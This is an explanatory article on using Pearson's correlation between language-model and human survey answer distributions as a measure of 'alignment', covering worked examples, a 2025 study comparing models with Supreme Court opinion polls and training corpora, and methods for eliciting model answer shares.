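# Pearson correlation between model and human answer distributions as a measure of alignment

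## Survey answers, model answers and Pearson's r

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take the same opinion surveys as people. If it is asked the same question many times, its answers may spread over the options, as the answers of a thousand respondents would. One candidate for measuring how closely the two distributions agree is Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line. Some researchers call a high r between a model's answers and a population's answers "alignment".

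Researchers make such comparisons partly because they worry about models' influence. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that some questions, such as whether the death penalty should exist, have no correct answer. A chatbot's reply to such a question can still sway readers. Its slant is hard to predict because so many people have shaped it, from the internet users whose writing went into the training data to the paid raters who judged the model's drafts. Opinion polls suit these comparisons well because experts have already chosen the topics and worded the questions, the multiple-choice format goes into a prompt almost unchanged, and pollsters record how each demographic group answered.

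Other researchers want to use models in place of survey respondents. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) mentions policy testing and market research among the possible uses. A simulated panel is useful only if it answers roughly as the real one would, so this work also requires measuring how closely the answers match.

### Answer distributions

A closed survey question offers a fixed set of options, and each respondent picks one. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on models and Asian public opinion, describes the usual way to combine the answers. Each response counts as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and a weighted average over all respondents gives each option's share. The weights correct for an unrepresentative sample. If too few young people took part, for example, each young respondent counts for more. Together, the shares add up to 1 and form the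 answer distribution.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) discusses a survey question that asked people in many countries whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. In the United States, 41.2% of respondents chose the economy, compared with 48.7% in Turkey and 83.1% in Russia. The model tested in the paper gave that answer a probability of 1.35%.

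That last figure is a token probability. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the prompt ends just where an option letter such as A or B should follow, a researcher can get the whole answer distribution from one pass through the model by reading off the probabilities of the option letters and rescaling them to add up to 1.

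The alternative is to have the model answer the question many times and count how often it picks each option. If 18 of 30 replies pick option A, its share is 0.6. When the reply is a bare letter and the sampling settings are neutral, the shares approach the token probabilities as the number of runs grows. When the model writes out some reasoning before it chooses, the probabilities at the start of the reply no longer capture the choice, so counting is the practical method. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tabulated 25 studies of this general kind. Five used token probabilities, and ten generated only one answer each time they posed a question, which gives no distribution to compare.

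The correlation can also be computed for respondents that are not people. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) applies it to questions about US Supreme Court cases and uses the word "entity" for a group of survey respondents, the justices of the court, a model's responses or the content of its training text. An entity is anything with an answer distribution on the question set. Its distributions form a table with one row per question and one column per option. Each entry is the share of the entity's answers to that question that fall on that option, so every row adds up to 1.

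When each question has two options, one column is enough because the two shares add up to 100%. The researcher decides which option counts as "support" and keeps that column, which contains the entity's support shares.

### The coefficient, with a small example

Suppose a town polls its residents on four proposals, and a researcher asks a model about the same four. The figures are invented percentages.

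| Proposal | Residents: support | Residents: oppose | Model: support | Model: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the school day | 30 | 70 | 10 | 90 |
| Close the centre to cars | 50 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Build a second airport | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Plant more street trees | 80 | 20 | 90 | 10 |

Call the residents' support shares x and the model's support shares y, and write x̄ and ȳ for the two averages. Pearson's r is

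r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

where Σ means "add up over the questions". The residents' average is 55, so their deviations from it are −25, −5, 5 and 25. The model's average is 50, with deviations −40, 10, −10 and 40. Multiplying the deviations pair by pair gives 1,000, −50, −50 and 1,000, which add up to 1,900. The squared deviations add up to 1,300 for the residents and 3,400 for the model. So r is 1,900 divided by the square root of 1,300 × 3,400, or about 0.90.

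In the top half of the formula, a question raises r when both entities are above their own average on it, or both below, and lowers r when they are on opposite sides, as happens here with the cars and the airport. The bottom half keeps the result between −1 and 1 by scaling it. A value of 1 means that the four points, plotted on a chart, lie exactly on a rising line, −1 means they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation. If an entity has the same support share on every question, the bottom half is zero and r is undefined.

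The formula for r uses only deviations from averages, so some large differences between model and human answers don't affect it. Adding 10 points to each of the model's support shares also raises their average by 10, which leaves the deviations and r unchanged. Multiplying the shares by any positive number b multiplies every deviation by b. This multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction by b, so b cancels. For the same reason, r is the same whether the shares are in percent or fractions.

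Pearson's r does not change when either list of ratings is shifted or multiplied by a positive number, so researchers use it to compare ratings on different scales. *Machine individuality* (2026) compares models' ratings of words with published human ratings. The human scores for how pleasant a word is run from 0 to 1 and the models' scores from −3 to 3, but neither needs to be converted. Multiplying one list by a negative number, however, turns r into −r. The models' ratings of arousal, roughly how exciting a word is, ran the opposite way from the human ones, so the researchers replaced each rating x with 10 − x before correlating.

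With opinions, the same property is a drawback. If the invented model's support shares were halved, to 5, 30, 20 and 45, it would oppose all four proposals by a majority, while the residents back the airport and the trees. The average gap between model and residents would double from 15 points to 30, yet r would still be 0.90. This is because r measures whether the model and people lean further towards support on the same questions, each relative to their own average, and not whether the shares themselves are close.

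### How researchers came to use it

The best-known early comparisons used distance measures, which quantify how close two sets of answers are. In March 2023, Santurkar and colleagues released OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's American polls, with answers from 60 demographic groups. They used the Wasserstein distance because it accounts for how far apart answers are on the scale, whereas simpler measures treat "a fair amount" and "not at all" as equally far from "a great deal". On their score, each of the 60 groups resembled the American public as a whole more closely than any of the nine models did.

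Three months later, Durmus and colleagues introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. They based their similarity score on another distance, the Jensen-Shannon distance. The one model they tested, from the AI company Anthropic, gave answers most similar to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They noted that their method would also work with other similarity measures.

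Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) had already used correlation in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*. They turned survey questions into fill-in-the-blank sentences in 13 languages and checked, for instance, whether a model favoured "important" or "unimportant" as the missing word in a statement about time for home life. They then compared the results with national survey scores using Spearman's correlation, which is related to Pearson's but uses only rank order, and found weak agreement.

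*Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023), from the same month as GlobalOpinionQA, uses Pearson's r to compare model scores with survey ratings. The model score for each topic and country is the difference in log probability between endings such as "always justifiable" and "never justifiable". The survey score is an average rating between −1 and 1. The two scores have no common unit, so a direct distance between them would mean little, but r doesn't require one. One version of OpenAI's GPT-3 reached an r of 0.85 with moral ratings from a sample of English speakers, but only 0.41 with topic-by-topic ratings from 55 countries.

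Kim and Baek (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models on Cross-Cultural Values in Connection with Training Methodology*, scored each answer option between −1 and 1, averaged the scores for each question, and correlated the model's averages with people's. Of the 25 studies in Libovický's table, only theirs uses Pearson's r for the comparison. The table is incomplete (Ramezani and Xu are missing), but r does seem to be a minority choice, and Xu and colleagues were unusual in 2025 in using it to define alignment between answer distributions.

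### Three meanings of "alignment"

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues complained in *The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023) that "alignment" lacks a shared definition. They listed writers who define it as fitting a system to people's wants, intents, goals, standards or idealised preferences. The word has at least three meanings in the work on surveys, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Santurkar and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues after them, use "alignment" to mean similarity to a population's answers. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a study of ten models and European survey data, likewise defines an alignment score as the level of agreement between one respondent's answers and a model's majority answers. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) makes similarity a possible design goal, under which a model would be as likely to give each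 response as the reference population is.

A model's measured similarity to humans depends on whose answers it is compared with, and a comparison with the whole population can hide errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other favour an option. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still gets the overall figure of 50% exactly right.

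A model can predict a group's answers without giving those answers as its own, much as a pollster can forecast how Republicans will vote without voting that way. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models to represent a particular group and measured the average error in the resulting answer shares, where 0 is a perfect match. When GPT-4 wrote out the percentages it expected, its error was 0.229. When the researchers read its token probabilities instead, the error was 0.550, worse than the 0.363 from giving every option an equal share.

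Grief-Albert and colleagues call the written-out forecast "estimation". They use "emulation" for answers that a model gives one at a time, in the role of a respondent, and that researchers then add up. On 59 Pew questions about the economy, they compared three base models, trained only to continue text, with versions trained further as assistants. The largest assistant model was better than its base version at estimation, with an average error of 0.185 against 0.223, but worse at emulation, with 0.427 against 0.274. Researchers can compute r for either kind of output, and a reader can't tell from the coefficient alone which ability it describes.

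Alignment can mean having acceptable values. This is closer to what AI companies usually mean when they call a model aligned, which is that it is helpful, honest and unlikely to do harm. A model can resemble a population without having these qualities. Santurkar and colleagues point out that a closer match with some groups could mean a closer match with racist views, and they offer their scores as a way to probe models rather than as a target. Durmus and colleagues also decline to say what level of representation would be ideal.

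Training for acceptable behaviour can reduce a model's power to predict people. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested 120 pairs of models, each a base model and its "aligned" counterpart. They used Pearson's r to compare the models' predicted probabilities with more than 10,000 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion and other multi-round games. The base model had the higher r in 213 of the 235 comparisons that remained after they excluded pairs with unusable output or with very low correlations for both models. In one-shot games and simple lotteries, the aligned model had the higher r more often. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people in those settings act more as theory says they should, whereas over several rounds they start to retaliate and return favours, which aligned models are less likely to predict.

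## The 2025 study of Supreme Court cases that defined the measure

A language model's political answers might match the slant of its training text more closely than they match public opinion. Xu and colleagues set out to measure both similarities with the same correlation coefficient. They needed questions that people had already answered and that were also widely discussed online, so they chose US Supreme Court cases on issues such as abortion, gun ownership and voting rights.

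### The survey

The human answers come from *A decade-long longitudinal survey* (Jessee, Malhotra and Sen, 2022), which compared the court's rulings with the public's views on the same issues. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,500 American adults in April 2010, 2,000 in April 2020 and 2,158 in April 2021. It chose people from its online panel to match a representative sample of the population, then weighted the answers.

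The three rounds covered 32 cases: ten, ten and twelve. Jessee and colleagues chose the most prominent ones using press lists and, for the last round, help from the *New York Times*'s Supreme Court reporter. Each question had two options and dealt with the policy at stake, because few respondents could judge the legal reasoning. One asked whether states could prohibit in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The court sided with the churches, and 53.6% of respondents agreed with it (77.4% of Republicans and 29.0% of Democrats). The party groups include people who called themselves independent but said they felt closer to one party.

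Jessee and colleagues did not use correlation. They treated every respondent and every justice as a voter on the cases and placed them all on one left-right scale, using the model

P(voter i supports the ruling in case j) = Φ(βⱼxᵢ − αⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on the scale, βⱼ measures how strongly that position affects support for the ruling, and αⱼ is higher for rulings that attract less support in general. Φ, the cumulative normal curve, turns the result into a probability. In 2010 and 2020 the court's position was close to that of the average American. In 2021, after Amy Coney Barrett replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, it was close to that of the average Republican. A change over one year could be temporary, so *Is the Supreme Court veering rightward?* (2026) repeats the method.

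Xu and colleagues took only the answer shares from this project and named the dataset SCOPE. For each case, the support share of the public, the Democrats or the Republicans is the percentage of that group who agreed with the court's ruling. The court also counts as an entity, and its support share is the fraction of justices who voted with the majority, which is never below half.

### How the models and the training text got their shares

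All eight models had further training to follow instructions or hold conversations. Seven are open models from 2024 or earlier, and the eighth is OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each model answered each question 30 times, five for each combination of three formats and two option orders. Its support share for a question is the fraction of those replies that backed the ruling.

Training text can't be asked questions, so Xu and colleagues had to construct a share for it. They examined five large collections of training text, or corpora: Dolma, RedPajama, OSCAR, C4 and The Pile. For each case they searched a corpus for two topic keywords and the names of the parties. For *Baze v. Rees*, a case about executions, the search terms were "lethal injection", "capital punishment", "Baze" and "Rees". They kept only documents short enough for the next step, which meant under about 4,000 words. In Dolma this left 57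 documents for a case about police entering private property without a warrant, and 2,005 for a case about immigrants who had arrived as children. The total for all 32 cases was a little under 15,000 documents, from a corpus of three trillion tokens.

Meta's Llama 3 70B then read each document alongside a one-sentence opinion about the case. It rated the document's support for that opinion from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly supportive), or marked the two as unrelated. Rescaling the average rating, S, gave the corpus's support share. The worked example on Xu and colleagues' poster converts an average of 4 to 0.75 support and 0.25 opposition, which matches the formula (S − 1)/4. Dolma's average was 4.75 for the ruling that employers may not fire people for being gay, a share of 0.94, and 1.46 for a ruling in favour of paying college athletes, a share of 0.12. The rescaling makes the ratings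 look like survey shares but doesn't change r.

Xu and colleagues defined the alignment between two entities as the correlation of their distributions, ρ(D₁, D₂) = CORR(D₁, D₂). D₁ and D₂ are the two entities' tables of shares, with a share for every case, and CORR "calculates the Pearson correlation coefficients when averaged across questions". That wording allows more than one calculation. Their poster doesn't mention averaging and defines alignment as the Pearson correlation between the two distributions.

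### The results

The clearest results came from the two OLMo models, which the Allen Institute for AI trained on Dolma. The correlation (r) with Dolma was 0.63 for OLMo-instruct and 0.57 for OLMo-sft. If there were no real relation, correlations this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

| Model | Corpus listed as its training text | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-instruct | Dolma | 0.63 with Dolma |
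| OLMo-sft | Dolma | 0.57 with Dolma |
| Llama 3 70B | RedPajama (approximate) | 0.53 with RedPajama, 0.48 with Democrats |
| Llama 3 8B | RedPajama (approximate) | Significant with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR |
| Gemma 7B | Unknown | Significant with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR |
| GPT-4o | Unknown | Significant with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR |
| T0 | C4 (approximate) | Significant only with the public |
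| BLOOMZ | OSCAR and The Pile (approximate) | Not significant with Dolma, RedPajama or OSCAR |

Most correlations with survey respondents were too weak to be significant. The exceptions were Llama 3 70B, which correlated with Democrats, and T0, which correlated with the public as a whole.

Xu and colleagues also used the Williams test, which checks whether a model correlates more strongly with one entity than with another when all three have answered the same questions. GPT-4o and the two OLMo models correlated significantly more strongly with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR than with the human groups. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama and 0.48 with Democrats, a difference that could easily be due to chance. T0's correlation with the public was significantly higher than with the court, but not significantly higher than with Democrats or any of the corpora. Xu and colleagues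 cite the results for Llama 3 70B and T0 as a reason not to rank entities by the size of r alone.

Overall, the study concludes that the models are aligned mainly with their pretraining data (the text from the first and longest stage of training) rather than with the people surveyed.

### Which models support that conclusion

A model fully supports the conclusion only if it resembles its own training text and resembles that text more than it resembles people. The two OLMo models clearly meet both conditions. GPT-4o resembles three corpora more than it resembles people, but OpenAI has not disclosed its training data, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o resembles the text it learned from. Llama 3 70B correlates about as well with Democrats as with RedPajama. Among the corpora, T0 correlated most strongly with C4, which is listed as its training text, but that correlation was not significant.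 Xu and colleagues suggest that BLOOMZ's training in many languages exposed it to political views that the English-language corpora lack. That may be right, but they did not test it.

Only the OLMo models were trained on exactly the corpus used in the comparison. For the Llama models, T0 and BLOOMZ, the listed corpus is an approximation, because their developers filtered the text, added other data or kept the original private. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the substitutes as the closest public versions.

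Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR correlate highly with one another, and six of the eight models correlate significantly with all three, including two models whose training data are unknown. Xu and colleagues attribute this to similar political leanings in the corpora and in the models trained on them, which is plausible. However, a high r with Dolma doesn't show that Dolma is the source of a model's answers, since a model trained on RedPajama would probably also have a high r with Dolma. The claim that each model resembles its own corpus fits the results no better than the broader claim that these models resemble English-language web text.

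Ten of the cases come from the 2010 survey, but Xu and colleagues collected GPT-4o's answers in November 2024, and public opinion may have changed in between. In 2020 and 2021, respondents gave their views before the court had ruled, whereas the models may have been trained on later text that includes news of the rulings and reactions to them. Either difference could lower the correlation between models and people for reasons that have little to do with the models' values.

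### How well the ratings measure the text

Llama 3 70B, which rates the articles, is also one of the eight models under test. Suppose its own answers favour a ruling on gun control, and this tends to make it rate articles about the case as more favourable to the ruling than they are. The corpus's share for that case would then move towards Llama's answer, and Llama's r would rise without any change in the text. Other chat models with similar answers would also get a higher r.

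Xu and colleagues checked Llama's ratings against human judgement. A research assistant, a native English speaker from the United States, rated a random sample of the documents (80 according to the main text, 60 according to the appendix), and the Spearman correlation with Llama's ratings was 0.68. On the first 20 documents, the correlation between the research assistant and the paper's first author was 0.76, so Llama agreed with a person nearly as well as two people agreed with each other. This is decent evidence that Llama can tell a supportive document from a hostile one. It is weaker evidence against the bias described above, because Spearman's correlation over a mixed sample depends on the overall order of the documents, and a rater that was half a point too generous on every gun case could still correlate well with human ratings.

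There is some evidence that Llama's own leanings were not driving the results. If they were, Llama 3 70B should have some of the highest correlations with the corpora, but its 0.53 with RedPajama is lower than OLMo-instruct's 0.63 with Dolma, although these figures involve different corpora. A second set of ratings from an unrelated model would be a better check.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the averages depend on which documents the search found. For each case, they drew 100 random subsets, each with 80% of the documents, and recalculated the average rating. The average barely changed, and they concluded that their results are resilient to changes in the documents. The test shows that the averages don't depend on a few unusual documents. But every subset comes from the same keyword search and keeps the same ratings, so the test can't detect bias in the search or the ratings. The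 researchers acknowledge that other keywords might bring up different documents.

The corpus's support share comes from an average rating, so even with perfect ratings it mixes how many documents take a side with how strongly they take it. A corpus gets a share of 0.5 if every document on a case is a neutral news report rated 3, but also if half the documents are strongly for the ruling and half are strongly against it. For survey respondents, 0.5 can only mean an even split. A corpus in which every document is mildly supportive gets 0.75, as if a quarter of the documents were opposed. Corpus and survey shares can still be compared using Pearson's r, which doesn't need a common unit.

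The direction of some ratings is also uncertain. In *McDonald v. Chicago*, the court ruled that the constitutional right to own guns binds state and local governments, which put Chicago's handgun ban in doubt. In the rating prompt they print as an example, Xu and colleagues ask whether a document supports the opinion that state and local governments should be able to ban handguns, which is the opposite position. They mention no step that reverses the ratings afterwards. If there was none, Dolma's average of 4.47 for this case indicates strong support for handgun bans and enters the correlation with the wrong sign. The printed example may just contain a mistake, which anyone can check against the code they released.

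The paper lists Dolma's average ratings and the public's support shares for the 32 cases, and the correlation between them is about −0.01. Either web text and the public really favour different rulings, or the ratings don't capture the text's opinions well. A model can still correlate with both. When two sets of answers are uncorrelated, the squares of a model's correlations with them can add up to as much as 1, so OLMo-instruct, whose correlation with Dolma was 0.63, could have had a correlation of up to about 0.78 with the public.

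### Correlation and cause

A correlation between text and answers does not show that the text produced the answers. Both could reflect another factor, such as which side of a case has more familiar arguments. The later training that all eight models received could also have shifted their answers in the same direction. Xu and colleagues describe their method as an alternative to causal experiments. Other researchers have trained existing models further on chosen text and watched their answers change, but repeating the first stage of training with different text would be very expensive.

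The study's wording changed between versions. The preprint's conclusion reports a significant alignment between models and training corpora. The version in the Association for Computational Linguistics' *First Workshop on Large Language Model Memorization* (2025) has the same correlations, adds a column of random values as a baseline, and presents the findings as evidence about memorisation. It suggests that political bias in models "may be at least partly" a result of memorising biased content. This is cautious about cause, but memorisation is a narrower claim than resemblance, and the study did not test whether any model could reproduce the documents that the search found.

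Xu and colleagues also rated documents from Tulu, a set of example instructions and replies, and UltraFeedback, a set of rated replies, both of which the Allen Institute used to turn OLMo into a chat model. They found no significant correlation with OLMo's answers, but this is little evidence about the influence of later training because so few cases could be compared. They point out that the search found relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases in Tulu and 10 in UltraFeedback. With ten cases, r has to reach about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so even a correlation as strong as OLMo-sft's 0.57 with Dolma would not have been significant.

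### A larger comparison with newer models

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, avoid several of these problems. They studied OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, three model families with open training text and little or no overlap between their corpora. They drew random samples, including about 474,000 documents from OLMo 3's main corpus, instead of searching for keywords. Two language models identified the documents with a political slant, and a third, GPT-5.4 mini, labeled whether each one supported or opposed eight broad policies, such as expanded social welfare or restrictive migration. They did not measure the opinions of the three models used for this classification.

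A corpus's score on each policy is (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O is the number that oppose it. The score weights each document equally and excludes neutral ones. The models' scores come from their answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. Each model answered each statement 2,160 times in varied wordings.

The correlations were higher than in the Supreme Court study, averaging 0.88. They ranged from 0.66 for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, to 0.96 for OLMo 3 after its first round of post-training. Only Pythia's correlation was not significant. Xu and colleagues had found no significant correlation for post-training data, but here those data correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with the versions of OLMo 3 trained on them. A shortage of documents therefore probably explains the earlier null result, though the two studies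 differ in models and topics.

Each of these correlations is based on only eight points, one per policy, so the estimates are imprecise. Falcon2's r of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. The four pretraining corpora also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, which makes it even harder than in the Supreme Court study to tell whether a model follows its own corpus or web text in general. Ceron and colleagues state that their correlations don't show that changing the data would change a model's opinions. They did not compare the models with survey respondents, so their results don't show whether models resemble their training text more than they resemble people.

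Nobody appears to have repeated the Supreme Court comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers could compare the leading commercial models with the public, but they could not test those models against their own training text because the developers disclose too little about it.

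## Collecting the answers of people and of models

The correlation between a model's answers and a population's is calculated from two sets of answer shares, and researchers make several choices in producing each set. A poor choice can add random error to the shares or bias them consistently, and these two kinds of error affect r differently.

### Answers from people

Researchers should use the survey's weights, but a few people with large weights can sway the result, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests. Its effective size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each respondent's weight. If half of 1,500 respondents have a weight of 1.5 and the other half 0.5, the effective size is 1,200.

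The standard error of a share, roughly the typical gap between the sample's figure and the true one, is

√[p(1 − p)/n]

where p is the true share and n is the number of independent answers. It is largest when p is 0.5. With 1,500 respondents it is then 1.3 percentage points, or 1.4 if the effective size is 1,200. With 30 answers from a model it is 9.1 points. About 95% of samples fall within two standard errors of the truth, so a share from 30 answers could easily be 18 points off. When researchers compare a national poll with 30 replies from a model, nearly all the random error is on the model's side.

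Subgroups have larger sampling errors than the full sample. For a group of 100 people, the standard error can reach 5 percentage points, and noisier shares tend to give a lower r. A small group can therefore look less similar to a model than the whole public, even if its true opinions are equally similar.

Suppose 45% of respondents support a policy, 35% oppose it and 20% answer "don't know". The support share is 45% if the researcher keeps the "don't know" answers in the total and 56% if the researcher drops them. The proportion of these answers varies between questions, so this choice can change which policies look most popular. The researcher should handle "don't know" answers the same way for people and models, and should decide whether to offer the model that option. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier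 (2025) put 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, to nine models. Removing the "don't know" option left the answer distribution of Llama 3.3 70B exactly the same on 73% of the questions, but the distribution of the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B stayed the same on only 11%.

The date of the survey also matters, as with the Supreme Court cases from 2010. Researchers often use the seventh wave of the World Values Survey for these comparisons. It ran from 2017 to 2022, so some of its answers were nine years old by 2026. A change in opinions affects r only if they change more on some questions than on others, which they usually do.

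### Three ways to get shares from a model

A researcher can get a distribution from a model by counting its repeated answers, reading its token probabilities, or prompting it to write out the whole distribution, for example as "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%". A distribution written out this way is a forecast of other people's answers rather than a record of the model's own.

Meister and colleagues compared all three methods on five models imitating particular groups. The questions covered politics, international issues and interest in books. To collect repeated answers, they had each model write a string of 30 letters in a single reply, one letter per imagined respondent. They scored each method by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

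| Source of the shares | Average total variation distance from the human answers |
|---|---|
| Percentages stated by the model | 0.226 to 0.291 |
| String of 30 letters | 0.278 to 0.328 |
| Token probabilities | 0.455 to 0.550 |
| Equal share for every option | 0.363 |
| 30 random draws from the true human distribution | 0.115 |

The last row shows the error that even a perfect imitator would have with only 30 draws. Token probabilities did worse than giving every option an equal share because the models put nearly all the probability on one or two options. Lack of knowledge can't fully explain this. In a separate test, the researchers told a model the exact chance that a biased coin would land heads, then asked it to simulate a flip. Its token probabilities were far from the stated chance, but its written percentages and its strings of 30 flips were close.

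Meister and colleagues also asked crowd workers to estimate the groups' answers to the questions about politics and books. The workers' estimates had an average distance of 0.250, compared with 0.204 to 0.259 for the models' stated percentages on the same questions. The researchers point out that the workers' result is a weak standard, because people are known to be bad at guessing what supporters of the other party think.

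Later studies mostly agree that stated distributions come closest to people's. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) scored models from 0 to 100 on three surveys. The strongest models from five families averaged 80.1 with stated distributions, 64.0 with five repeated answers and 64.1 with one answer to each of five paraphrases of the question. There were exceptions, such as the small OLMo 2 7B, which did better with repeated answers on American opinion questions. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports that, on a US election survey, stated distributions had about the right spread, while simulated individuals agreed with one another far too much.

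However, the distribution a model states may not match how it would answer. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three models to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical member of a national group. On 37% of the questions, the top answer in the stated distribution was not the model's most probable reply. Human answers had an average entropy (a measure of how evenly answers spread over the options) of 0.77. Stated distributions were slightly too even, at 0.83 to 0.87, and token probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51.

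Most of the advantage of stated distributions seems to come from this better spread. Liu and colleagues found that the top answers from the two methods were about equally close to people's top answers. After Kambhatla and colleagues used part of the human data to fit a statistical adjustment to the models' shares, all three methods averaged about 85. If a model's shares are too extreme by the same factor on every question, its distance score gets worse while r stays the same. The choice of method may therefore matter less for r than the figures above suggest, but these studies scored the methods by distance and did not test this.

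Researchers should measure a model's own answers using repeated replies or token probabilities. Token probabilities have no sampling error for a given prompt, but they aren't available for many commercial models. Percentages stated by the model are suited to forecasting public opinion, and a high r for them is evidence of a good forecast.

### Temperature and repeated replies

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. A temperature of T raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T. If a model gives one of two options a probability of 90% at a temperature of 1, the odds are 9 to 1. At a temperature of 2, the odds fall to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. At 0.7, the probability rises to 96%. At 0, the model always picks the more likely option, which is called greedy decoding. Libovický compared greedy decoding with sampling.

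The shares of sampled replies match the model's own probabilities only at a temperature of 1. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers commonly sample five replies at a temperature of 0.7, which gives an option with a probability of 10% an 81% chance of never appearing. At a temperature of 1, that chance is still 59%, so five replies are too few at either temperature.

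Even at a temperature of 1, many chat models give almost the same answer every time. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o answer American poll questions in the role of various respondents. They repeated 100 combinations of respondent and question 50 times each, and for 57 of them, all 50 answers were identical. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of the replies. Newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also picked some numbers more often than others.

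Raising the temperature helps little. In one of the researchers' tests, where the model was supposed to choose between options in fixed proportions, a 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's maximum is 2. Jang and colleagues trace much of the problem to the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In the OLMo 2 family, the average distance from the requested proportions rose at every stage of that training, from 0.24 to 0.44.

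If replies to the same prompt are nearly identical, more of them add little information. Survey statisticians deal with a similar problem when they interview several people from the same household. They divide the number of answers by the design effect,

1 + ρ(m − 1)

where m is the number of answers in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same cluster. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, applied this to 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which chose between two courses of action in 225 scenarios. Each model answered every scenario 30 or 50 times at a temperature of 0. The median ρ was 0.985. Each model gave between 6,338 and 11,200 usable replies, but these were worth only 214 to 296 independent ones, or about one per scenario.

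Xu and colleagues spread 30 replies over six prompts for the Supreme Court cases, so the replies are not 30 independent draws. Each prompt is a cluster of five replies, and by the same formula the effective number of replies is 30/(1 + 4ρ). If ρ is 0.5, the effective number is 10 and the standard error can reach 16 points. If all five replies to a prompt are always the same, the effective number is 6 and the standard error can reach 20 points.

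These larger errors apply when the six prompts are treated as a sample of all reasonable wordings. They are usually the relevant ones, because most readers care about the model's answers in general. For the average over just those six prompts, the standard error is still at most 9 points, and it is zero if each prompt always gets the same answer. The larger errors may be somewhat too high for Xu and colleagues' prompts, because these covered both possible orders of the two options and only the wording was a sample.

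For the same number of replies, using more prompts is better than repeating each one more often. Didenko and colleagues cite a calculation by Žatuchin in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

### Option order, labels and wording

Early models' choices often depended more on an option's letter than on its content. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, on matters such as sex, income and health insurance, and read the token probabilities. Every model had a substantial bias, typically towards the option labelled A, and the bias was strongest in the smaller models. GPT-2 could appear to represent a mostly male or a mostly female population, depending on the order of the two answers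 to the question about sex.

The researchers then averaged each model's answers over many orders of the options. The base models gave every option a nearly equal share on every question. Models with further training as assistants varied more between questions, but their answers were still closer to equal shares than to the census. Even GPT-4, the model most similar to people, was closer to the census on only 6 of the 25 questions.

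A model that spreads its answers evenly will be closest, on a distance measure, to whichever group is most evenly divided. This helps explain why Santurkar and colleagues found that base models most resembled people who were moderate, on lower incomes, or Protestant or Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that these groups had the most even answers in those polls. The same effect appeared when Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by their similarity to a 2025 OLMo model's stated distributions. Mongolia came second because its respondents were almost evenly divided. Pearson's r over support shares doesn't reward evenness, since it is undefined for a model with a share of 50% on every question.

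Later models don't all spread their answers almost equally across the options. *SocioBench* (2025) compared a sample of model answers with those of real respondents and found that Qwen3-32B spread its answers too evenly, while Llama 3.3 70B concentrated them too much. In Jang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's repeated answers were also too concentrated.

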